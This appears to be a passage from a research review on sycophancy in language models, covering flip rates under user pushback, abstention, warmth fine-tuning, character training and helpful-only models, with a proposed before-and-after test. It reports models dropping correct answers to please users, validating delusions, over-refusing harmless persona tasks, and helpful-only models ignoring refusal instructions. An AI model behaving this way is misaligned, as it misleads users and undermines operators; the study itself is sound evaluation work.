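Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, also found that larger models in a family resist pressure better. They gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a false claim from a supposed expert, and counted how often each model chose the expert's wrong answer. Within Qwen 2.5, this rate fell from 94% at 1.5 billion parameters to 69% at 7 billion and 36% at 14 billion. Within Gemma 3, it fell from 79% at 4 billion to 40% at 27 billion. GPT-5 followed the expert only 4% of the time. Size isn't the only factor, though, since the older GPT-4 followed the expert 80% of the time.

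A follow rate exaggerates the sycophancy of models with low accuracy, because it includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. Qwen 2.5-1.5B answered only 44% of the questions correctly without pressure, so at least 50 points of its 94% follow rate came from questions it already got wrong. Even so, its accuracy fell to 4% under pressure, a loss of at least 91% of its correct answers (40 of 44 points). GPT-4 fell from 72% to 18%, so it lost at least 75% of its correct answers.

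Other studies disagree on whether smaller models are more sycophantic. Arvin found that wrong suggestions from simulated students reduced accuracy most in smaller models, according to *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), and De Marez and colleagues cite a similar result by Ranaldi and Pucci. But *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Wei and colleagues, who found that both scaling and instruction tuning increased sycophancy. De Marez and colleagues also cite Anagnostidis and Bulian, who found that larger Llama 2 chat models were easier to sway with explanations, and Kaiwei Zhang and colleagues, who found no clear pattern across model families.

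Some of this disagreement probably comes from mixing base and tuned models. In the 56-model study, flip rates fell steadily with size among tuned models but barely changed among base models. The kind of pressure may also matter, because when the pushback includes an explanation, a larger model may be better at following a bad argument. A regression on size, tuning and family in that study still left about 40% of the variation between models unexplained, so parameter count is a poor substitute for testing the model.

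### Pushback after an answer

People often object to a model's answer without suggesting an alternative. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested this with open trivia questions. The model answered, received a scripted objection and answered again. The objection expressed plain doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), claimed expertise, expressed distress or appealed to what other people had said. Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama-3.2-1B did so in 43.1%. After the same objections, the models corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers, respectively.

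Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, followed this up with eight instruction-tuned models, 568 questions and five wordings of each objection. To judge whether the objections helped overall, it's useful to have a rule from Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, drops a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

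$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak.$$

Pushback therefore helps only if the starting accuracy is below $c/(c+k)$. The last column below applies this rule to Aamir and Bin Adil's rates.

| | Right answers flipped | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 51% |
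| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 51% |

The balance between corrections and flips improves steadily with model size, but the flip rate itself doesn't fall steadily, and the smallest Qwen model flips less often than the next two. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that asking a model to double-check is harmful at 1 billion parameters but roughly neutral at 7 or 8 billion. "Roughly neutral" is a little generous, because equal rates cancel out only if the model starts with as many wrong answers as right ones, and Qwen2.5-7B got at least 345 of the 568 questions (61%) right. At that accuracy, its rates imply a loss of about 3.5 points. The correction rates also come from far fewer cases than the flip rates, so the break-even figures are rough.

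Lee found that the outcome also depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it settles on an answer. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, with the same expression of plain doubt as the only objection, and limited reply length in tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word).

| | Reply limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
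|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

When given room to reason, the two Qwen models corrected many more mistakes, and pushback raised their accuracy. The changes for OLMo are within the margin of error. An app that keeps replies short to save time on a phone could therefore lose most of the corrections that a user's doubt would prompt, while its model still gives up correct answers.

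However, multiple choice makes correction easier. A model that swapped every wrong answer for one of the other three options at random would correct a third of them. Qwen corrected 43%, so reasoning must have contributed something. Random switching offers no such help on open questions, which may partly explain why Aamir and Bin Adil's correction rates are lower, and why *Not One Belief* reports that empty challenges turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones.

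Lee's results also raise a doubt about the 56-model study by De Marez and colleagues, which read each model's choice without having it write a reply. When Lee made OLMo-2-7B choose immediately after the objection, it never changed its answer, but when it wrote a full reply, it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers. De Marez and colleagues did get many flips without replies, probably because their framings named the false answer, but the same models could have quite different flip rates in conversation.

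*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides more evidence that it matters whether an objection names an answer. The paper tested eleven frontier models with objections that assert the opposite answer and objections that only express doubt. A model's rank under one kind of objection was almost unrelated to its rank under the other. If that is also true of small models, a model that keeps its correct answer against a confident false claim may still give it up when asked "Are you sure?".

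### How much the wording and the grader matter

The exact wording of the pressure can matter as much as its type. In their first study, Aamir and Bin Adil found 32 questions on which Llama-3.2-1B gave up correct answers in response to distress but not to plain doubt, and 8 with the opposite pattern. With five wordings of each type of pressure, the counts were 30 and 35, so the original difference came from the particular sentences used.

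Other differences between families remained after the change. Qwen2.5-7B gave way only to plain doubt on 49 questions and only to distress on 15, while the counts for Llama-3.1-8B were 19 and 45. A developer who tests one kind of objection on one model can't assume that the result applies to another. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), several rounds of a user's wrong opinion produced more flips than a single round in all three models tested.

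Grading is another source of error. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the correct answer, Mars, but rejects it. In the first study, searching for the correct string missed 18 to 24 percentage points of the flips that a judge model found. But the judge agreed with one of the study's two authors on only 81% of the 200 replies they both labelled, and most of the disagreements made the models look worse than they were.

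Even the arithmetic has an effect. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model with less precise numbers, which saves memory, about one verdict in ten changed. Phones usually run models at reduced precision, so a model's flip rate on a phone needs its own test. (This doesn't mean that the rate itself changes by ten points, since the changed verdicts can go both ways.)

### Whether a model under pressure declines

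The 56-model study gave models no way to decline, so a model whose confidence in the truth fell from 88% to 27% counted as having flipped. In conversation, it might have said that it was no longer sure. That would be an abstention over-refusal, since the model had the right answer, but it would mislead the user less than a confident error.

The open-ended tests suggest that, on their own, small models rarely withdraw a correct answer without giving another. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first study, Qwen2.5-1.5B did this 9 times and flipped 266 times. Llama-3.2-1B did it 54 times and flipped 283 times.

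In the second study, three of the new wordings appeared to produce withdrawals in 25% to 30% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the original wording. When Aamir and Bin Adil checked these replies, they found that between half and 99% of them, depending on the model, were objections to the message itself. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it has no friends. After this correction, genuine withdrawals were still about ten times as common in Llama as in Qwen at similar sizes.

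Nobody had told these models that they could decline. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, made it an explicit option. They put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches to three hosted models, which had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". Each model saw the question alone, then with a user's false belief, and then with the same belief plus an instruction not to go along with the user unless the claim was true. These are the results with the models' reasoning mode off:

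| | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Question alone | 53.3% | 20.6% | 26.2% |
| | False belief | 51.7% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
| | False belief and instruction | 54.4% | 26.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Question alone | 51.5% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| | False belief | 47.4% | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| | False belief and instruction | 47.3% | 15.8% | 36.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Question alone | 44.3% | 12.5% | 43.2% |
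| | False belief | 42.1% | 21.6% | 36.3% |
| | False belief and instruction | 37.8% | 12.3% | 50.0% |

When the user stated a false belief, DeepSeek changed 18.4% of its correct answers to "Uncertain" and 12.1% to wrong ones. Doubao's bigger problem was that it abstained less often. Its wrong answers rose by 9.1 points, while its correct answers fell by 2.2 and its abstentions by 6.9. Most of the net increase in wrong answers therefore came from questions on which it had previously abstained and now agreed with the user. A test restricted to facts the model knows, like the 56-model study, doesn't measure this kind of error.

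Turning on reasoning mode made all three models less likely to change a correct answer to "Uncertain", but more likely to change "Uncertain" to the user's false answer. Qwen-Plus switched to the false answer on 56.1% of the questions it had been uncertain about.

The instruction removed Doubao's extra errors, but the model also gave fewer correct answers than before. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the instruction's effect, because that prompt also explained when to choose "Uncertain" and the others didn't. Some of the extra abstentions may come from the explanation.

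*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that models differ widely in how they respond when a user insists on a claim that the documents neither support nor contradict. The user's insistence raised abstention by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5, but barely changed it in Gemma. The user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the models may have abstained because they couldn't check it, regardless of the pressure.

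None of these studies gives small open models a clear "I don't know" option while a user pushes a false answer to a question the models can answer correctly. The closest evidence comes from Aamir and Bin Adil's first study, in which the two small models nearly always switched to a wrong answer when they gave in to pressure.

### Whether better calibration would make models easier to sway

If a large truth margin protects against pressure, some overconfidence may be useful. De Marez and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less overconfident could shrink its margin and make it flip more often, without the problem showing in its accuracy or calibration scores. They call this an open empirical question.

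The premise is plausible because instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes. Moon saw the same overconfidence in small models after preference training. So part of the margin that tuning adds may reflect overconfidence rather than better knowledge. A model that becomes more certain of everything would also be harder to talk out of its mistakes. The 56-model study kept only the questions on which the model already preferred the truth, so it can't show how much of the margin comes from overconfidence.

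Calibration training could cause more flips if it shrinks a model's margin but leaves the push unchanged. Suppose a model has a margin of 4, so it is 98% confident, but is right only 80% of the time on such questions. A push of 3 lowers its confidence to 73%, and it keeps its answer. Calibration training should bring its initial confidence down to 80%, which is a margin of about 1.4. If the push is still 3, the model's confidence falls to 17% and it flips. But if the training divides all the model's margins by the same number, the push shrinks to about 1.04, and the model keeps the right answer with 59% confidence. A uniform rescaling like this can't cause a flip, because it doesn't change whether the margin is larger than the push.

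Existing studies offer only indirect evidence on how training that lowers a model's confidence affects sycophancy. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models with at least 24 billion parameters answered each question by asking it up to 100 times. They then suggested a new, wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10.1% of the time if all their earlier answers had agreed, and 37.6% of the time if they hadn't. The models therefore switched more often when they were less certain. But uncertain questions are also harder, and comparing different questions can't show what happens when training lowers a model's confidence on the same question.

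Confidence only partly protects an answer from pressure. In Guo and colleagues' medical diagnosis questions, the models abandoned 29.0% of the answers they had given every time they were asked. In Lee's experiments with full replies, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the correct answers in which it had at least 90% confidence, and OLMo-2-7B gave up 12.8%. Huang and Zhang found that models flipped several times more often when they were close to undecided, but in the worst-affected cases about half of the flips were still on questions the models were certain about.

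*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how sycophancy training affects calibration by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model's calibration got somewhat worse, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The experiment didn't test how calibration training affects sycophancy.

De Marez and colleagues' conjecture itself appears to be untested. A direct test would train copies of the same small model with and without a method for reducing overconfidence, then measure margins, pushes and flips on the same known facts. The test should also include facts the model gets wrong and allow the model to decline to answer. If the calibrated copy gave up more correct answers but also corrected more mistakes or declined more often, the method might still be worth using.

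## Fine-tuning experiments: how a new character shifts refusals and errors

Instruction tuning changes a model's skills and manner at the same time, but a developer who wants a friendlier tutoring app hopes to change only the manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this is possible by training five models to sound warmer. The models then gave more wrong answers and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. The paper, from the Oxford Internet Institute, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

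### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. They sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals, which left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They included refusals so that the training wouldn't teach the models to stop refusing. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in the voice of a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep every fact unchanged.

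The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Only Llama-3.1-8B is a small language model. To check that the models had become warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much more likely the models' replies were after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and levelled off, so they tested the models after the second pass.

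The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The models wrote free-text replies and GPT-4o graded them. Some versions of each question added a personal remark, a false belief or both. For example, a user says they feel down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is.

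On plain questions, warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for task and model. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models had error rates 11 points higher than the originals. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than most of these averages and seems to describe the worst conditions.

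The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), has results for each model. The figures below are the points of accuracy that each model lost through warmth training. (The *Nature* version analysed 168 fewer replies out of about 440,000, so its figures may differ slightly.)

| Accuracy lost (points) | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief |
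|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

After fine-tuning for warmth, Llama-8B lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but lost 13 points when the user included one sad sentence. A developer who tested only plain questions would have concluded that the warmth did almost no harm to accuracy. Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, however, lost less accuracy with a sad user than on plain questions.

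Like PARROT's follow rates, the false-belief column includes errors that the models would have made anyway. A better measure is how much accuracy each version loses when the user adds the false belief. In Llama-8B this loss was 4.0 points before warmth training and 9.0 after. It also roughly doubled in Qwen-32B (3.8 to 7.3) and GPT-4o (2.4 to 5.1), but it barely changed in Llama-70B (6.7 to 6.4) and fell in Mistral-Small (7.4 to 5.6). Warmth training made those last two less accurate but no easier to sway, at least when the message contained nothing personal. When the user also expressed closeness to the model, a false belief lowered accuracy about 3 points more in their warm versions than in the originals.

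### Whether warmth itself caused the errors

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. On plain questions, cold Llama-70B was about 7 points more accurate than the original. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions.

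This is good evidence that the warm style caused the damage in those three models. The evidence is slightly weaker for GPT-4o, because the cold version needed a lower learning rate than the warm one, so each training step changed the model less.

Llama-8B, the only small model, had no cold version. It was also the only model whose score fell on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The drop was 8.6 points, so training may have damaged the model more broadly. But general damage should also have affected its answers to the plain questions, and it didn't. MMLU required answers in a fixed format, so a chattier model may also have lost marks for formatting. Settling this would require training a cold Llama-8B.

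Shorter replies explain little of the warm models' increase in errors. The warm models averaged 734 characters per reply and the originals 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people's own writing may link warmth with avoiding contradiction, and that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Their fine-tuning data may also have contributed. They identified "refusals" in the ChatGPT conversations by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", which would also catch replies that give in to a user's correction. One warm Mistral reply apologizes for an earlier mix-up, thanks the user for pointing it out, and then names the wrong leader of the Scottish National Party, although none of the test questions contained a correction. But the cold models were trained on the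 same conversations, so the data can't be the whole explanation.

### What happened to the refusals

The models' refusals also changed, in ways the error rates don't show. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues list the number of refusals by each model on each dataset, out of 14,000 replies for each of the three knowledge datasets and 2,675 for disinformation. These totals must apply to each version of a model separately, because five original and five warm models would then have produced 446,750 replies, close to the 439,960 in the analysis.

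| Refusals, original → warm (%) | MedQA | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 5.06 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.44 | 0.92 → 0.36 |
| Llama-70B | 4.52 → 0.36 | 0.13 → 0.57 | 1.31 → 0.47 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.43 → 0.65 | 0.10 → 1.05 | 0.67 → 1.86 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.23 → 0.46 | 0.05 → 0.66 | 1.90 → 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 → 0.25 | 0.02 → 0.03 | 0.93 → 0.57 |

Llama-8B's refusals on MedQA fell from 708 to 56 and Llama-70B's from 633 to 50. The cold version of Llama-70B refused 710 times, so training on these conversations didn't by itself reduce refusals. Mistral-Small's refusals on TruthfulQA rose from 94 to 261. These changes are large relative to the starting rates, but the rates are small, since no version of any model refused much more than one question in twenty. The 14,000 replies also come from only 500 questions, each asked in 28 versions, so 26 questions could account for all 708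 of Llama-8B's refusals.

Even the direction of these changes is uncertain, because Ibrahim and colleagues counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases, including "I am unable", "I am not able" and "I do not have". The instructions for the warm rewrites asked for contractions, so a model may have learned to write "I'm unable" or "I don't have", which the search would miss. Some of the apparent fall on MedQA could therefore come from contractions. The search could also overcount refusals, because it included "I can't", which would match a sympathetic "I can't imagine how hard this is". That might be why refusals rose on TriviaQA, where there is little reason to refuse. Measuring either effect would require reading the replies.

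The search also pooled abstentions with safety refusals, and a refusal to diagnose the user's brother could be either.

For the three knowledge datasets, Ibrahim and colleagues removed refusals before calculating error rates. When one version of a model refused a prompt, they probably also removed the other version's reply to it. The original and warm models refused 3,625 times on these datasets, but the analysis leaves out 6,790 replies, nearly twice as many. The original Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions is also 78.46% in the comparison with the warm model but 78.25% in the comparison with the cold one, as could happen if each comparison removed different pairs of replies.

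Removing pairs ensures that both versions are scored on the same questions. But if the original Llama-8B declined a medical question and the warm version guessed wrongly, neither reply counts, so the results leave out the new error. By the phrase count, warm Llama-8B answered 652 more MedQA prompts than the original, or 4.7% of the total. If half of those answers were wrong, the published error rates omit an increase of about 2.3 percentage points.

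Apart from the two Llama models on MedQA, no model's refusal rate in the table changed by more than 1.2 points, so refusals can't account for the overall rise in errors. Mistral-Small became more likely to refuse and much more likely to be wrong.

Refusals counted as correct answers on the disinformation questions. Llama-70B's refusals on these questions fell from 67 to 12, which could raise its error rate by up to 2.1 points even if its other answers stayed the same. Mistral-Small's refusals rose from 9 to 60, which could have offset up to 1.9 points of new errors.

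The warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench. GPT-4o judged the replies by their meaning and agreed with each of two human raters on 91.9% of a sample of 235. A developer who checked only AdvBench would have concluded that the new character had not changed refusals, even if the Llama models had become much more likely to answer medical questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't use a harmless set such as XSTest or FalseReject, so it's unknown whether safety over-refusal rose or fell.

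### Open Character Training

Warmth is a single trait. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published a method for training a whole persona into a small model. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with eleven personas that range from humorous and poetic to sycophantic and malicious. The method has three stages:

1. **Constitution.** A person writes about ten statements in the first person that describe the character. One of the humorous persona's is that it is not afraid to tease the user gently.
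2. **Preference distillation.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimization then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's reply to its own.
3. **Introspection.** The small model writes about its new character, producing 10,000 replies to ten prompts such as a request for a biography of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The developer then fine-tunes the model on all 12,000 texts, which add details of the character that the constitution left out.

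To measure the change in manner, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, then had a judge guess the choice from the reply. They repeated this across about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. Before training, the rankings of the three models, which came from different companies, had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving persona, the correlation was 0.87, so the models ended up with much the same character.

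They also tested whether the character lasted. Each trained model continued a conversation that its original version had begun in the usual assistant style. A classifier then predicted the persona from the reply, scoring between 0.86 and 0.95 (out of 1) for the three models. When training stopped after the first two stages, before introspection, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84, so introspection makes the character more persistent.

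Maiya and colleagues claim that this training changes manner more than content. Their example is the question "Where can I buy steroids?". The original Llama replies only that it can't help. The caring version suggests healthier approaches, the sarcastic one jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and mentions legal supplements, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. None of the replies names a place to buy steroids, and Maiya and colleagues count them all as refusals.

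That is one prompt, so it can't establish a refusal rate. The content also varies a little, because most of the other replies offer an alternative and the original doesn't. Phrase matching would measure the rate poorly, because in the quoted parts the original reply contains "I can't" but the caring and poetic ones contain no standard refusal phrase.

The benchmark scores give another way to check the claim. TruthfulQA is the most relevant of the five benchmarks because it tests whether a model prefers the truth to a popular falsehood:

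| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

Maiya and colleagues report notable losses only for the misaligned persona, whose constitution tells the model to mislead people. But Qwen also lost about 7 points with each of the two benevolent personas. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so these losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The loss is more surprising for the flourishing persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths. Some caution is needed because the same two personas raised Qwen's score on another benchmark, WinoGrande, by more than 10 points. Such a large gain from character training suggests that the original Qwen may have handled the test format badly, and that small differences in format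 could affect its other scores too.

For Llama and Gemma, the loving persona made little difference or helped slightly. This doesn't contradict the warmth study, because these tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers and include no sad or mistaken users. Llama-8B also did well on plain questions in the warmth study, and its performance dropped only when the user added something personal.

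The trained models are public, but their refusal, sycophancy and abstention rates appear to be unpublished. The remorseful persona plays down its own abilities and might abstain too often, while the impulsive one blurts out answers and might abstain too rarely. The sycophantic persona should change its answers under pushback more often than the others. If it did so no more often than the original model on facts it knew, that would strongly support the claim that character training changes a model's manner without changing the content of its answers.

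### Training a model never to refuse

Some developers train away refusals to produce a *helpful-only* model, which is supposed to comply with every request, harmful or not. Researchers use these models to test what a system could do in dangerous fields such as cyberattacks, because an ordinary model would refuse the test tasks.

In 2026, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes tested five models: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two modified Qwen models. None is small, but the problems the researchers found would matter to anyone who fine-tunes a model to refuse less.

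- Refusals remained. Sonnet 4.5 often declined harmful requests despite its training.
- Four of the five supported users who expressed delusions. Training a model not to refuse seems to have made it less willing to contradict people as well.
- The character was inconsistent. Sonnet 4.5 and one of the Qwen models would help with a harmful request and then, when asked about it, call their own reply inappropriate.

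On questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, the original Qwen3.5 gave the government's view in 72.5% of its replies and refused in another 21%. After its developers removed its refusals, it never refused, but it gave the government's view 96.5% of the time. Slanted answers had replaced almost all of the refusals, so the drop in refusal rate alone is a misleading measure of improvement.

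The researchers then tried to reproduce these problems by training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on a mix of mathematics problems and examples of compliance with harmful requests. The new models were also sycophantic, expressed regret about their answers, and ignored system prompt instructions to refuse. As a control, they replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. The control models still complied with few harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment, so the compliance examples caused the problems.

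Adding character training made the models more consistent. They also expressed regret about their answers less often and followed instructions to refuse. For this training, the researchers wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant and trained the models on questions about it, in some cases with synthetic documents describing the character. The models still often validated delusions, even though the training included material meant to prevent that.

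They also sounded colder. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, the models often answered the question without expressing sympathy. So a model can lose warmth and remain sycophantic, and the link between the two in the Oxford study doesn't hold for every kind of training. A developer can't assume that making a model less effusive will make it better at disagreeing.

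*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found milder problems in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which gave misaligned replies 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The effects may therefore depend largely on how a developer removes the refusals.

### Personas in the prompt

A developer can also create a character without changing the model, by describing the character in the system prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with the instructions they had used for the warm rewrites. The effects were smaller and less consistent than with training. In the preprint's tables, Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose by 4.4 points under the warm prompt, but fell by 3.7 points when the user was both sad and mistaken. Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief.

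*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 275 personas on 13 models and found that the more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between a persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy rate was 0.87. But the paper contradicts itself on whether adding a persona makes a model more sycophantic. According to one caption, most personas moved Llama towards truthfulness, but according to another, 94.9% of them moved it towards deception. The correlation is therefore useful for choosing between personas, but not for deciding whether to use one.

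Persona prompts can also cause needless refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 open models personas defined by race, gender, religion or disability, then gave them a harmless task.

| Refusals with a persona (%) | Logical inference | Rating politeness | Rating offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1 | 1.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
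| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1 | 7.7 | 13.2 |
| Average of all 16 models | 1.4 | 5.6 | 14.7 |

Llama 3 8B refused to rate offensiveness 14.1 percentage points more often with a persona than without one. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of the time with a persona and almost never without one. Refusal rates also varied with the persona's identity, averaging 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one across models and tasks. But the choice of model and task generally made a bigger difference, and the newest Llama and Qwen models hardly refused at all.

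The reasons given for these refusals varied by model: inappropriate content, too little context, or an AI's lack of personal opinions. The last kind of refusal is neither an abstention nor a safety refusal, and it is unlikely to affect a cheerful tutor, whose character doesn't depend on having a race or a religion.

A prompted character is easier to remove than a trained one. When Maiya and colleagues told models to stop role-playing, those with only a prompt often returned to the usual assistant style, while the trained ones tended to stay in character. This makes a prompt the safer way to try out a persona, but the results don't predict what training on the same persona will do, as Llama-70B's gain on plain questions under the warm prompt shows.

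### A before-and-after test

Anyone who changes a small model's character should test the original and the new version on the same prompts. The studies above suggest five sets:

| Prompts | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Factual questions, from easy to obscure | Right, wrong, abstained |
| Questions with no answer | Abstained, answered |
| Facts the original model knows, with pressure from the user | Kept, flipped, withdrawn |
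| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Answered, refused directly, refused indirectly |
| Harmful requests | Refused, answered safely, answered harmfully |

The pressure should include a stated false belief, a plain "Are you sure?", a sad remark, and a sad remark with a false belief. Without the sad remarks, the test would have missed most of the damage to Llama-8B. The first set should allow "I don't know" as an answer, and the wording that allows it should be the same for both versions.

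A third version of the model is worth training as a control, using the same method and the same conversations rewritten in a neutral style. If its results change as much as those of the new character, the training process caused the change, and a different persona won't help. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that pushing a model in random directions could change its refusals as much as pushing it in the intended one, which is another reason to include a control.

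The tester should then compare the outcomes for each question. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 factual questions before and after character fine-tuning:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 520 | 60 | 20 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 160 | 10 | 200 |
| Abstained before | 20 | 130 | 50 | 200 |
| Total after | 570 | 350 | 80 | 1,000 |

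Wrong answers rise from 200 to 350. Coverage rises from 80% to 92%, while selective accuracy falls from 75% to 62%. The biggest problem is that the new version guesses wrongly on 130 questions on which the original abstained.

If the tester drops every question that either version declined, 770 remain, and the 130 new confident errors are excluded. The error rate on the remaining questions rises from 24.7% to 28.6%, or 3.9 points, compared with 15 points over all 1,000 questions.

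Unusable replies also need to stay in the totals. Fine-tuning can make a small model repeat itself or go off topic, producing replies that are neither answers nor refusals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* puts repetitive and unclear replies in their own categories but still counts them towards the total. Leaving them out can mean that a test measures a much smaller share of some models' replies than of others'. When *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) filtered replies for coherence and relevance, only 15% to 48% of base models' replies remained, compared with over 90% for most models with later training.

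For the harmless requests, the tester needs a judge that detects polite deflections. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) labels direct and indirect refusals separately and counts both as over-refusal. A judge that works on harmful requests may fail on harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a safety judge was right on 98% of 120 test replies, but on harmless prompts its agreement with human labels was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge built for harmless prompts reached 0.81. The tester should also label a sample of replies from each version by hand, because a change of style can make a judge mislabel replies from one version but not the other.

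Tests with harmful requests should measure both whether the model refused and whether its reply was harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied more often than they produced harmful text, so some replies were neither refusals nor harmful. For example, a character that deflects questions about steroids with a poem would look dangerous if only refusals were counted, even though its replies were harmless.

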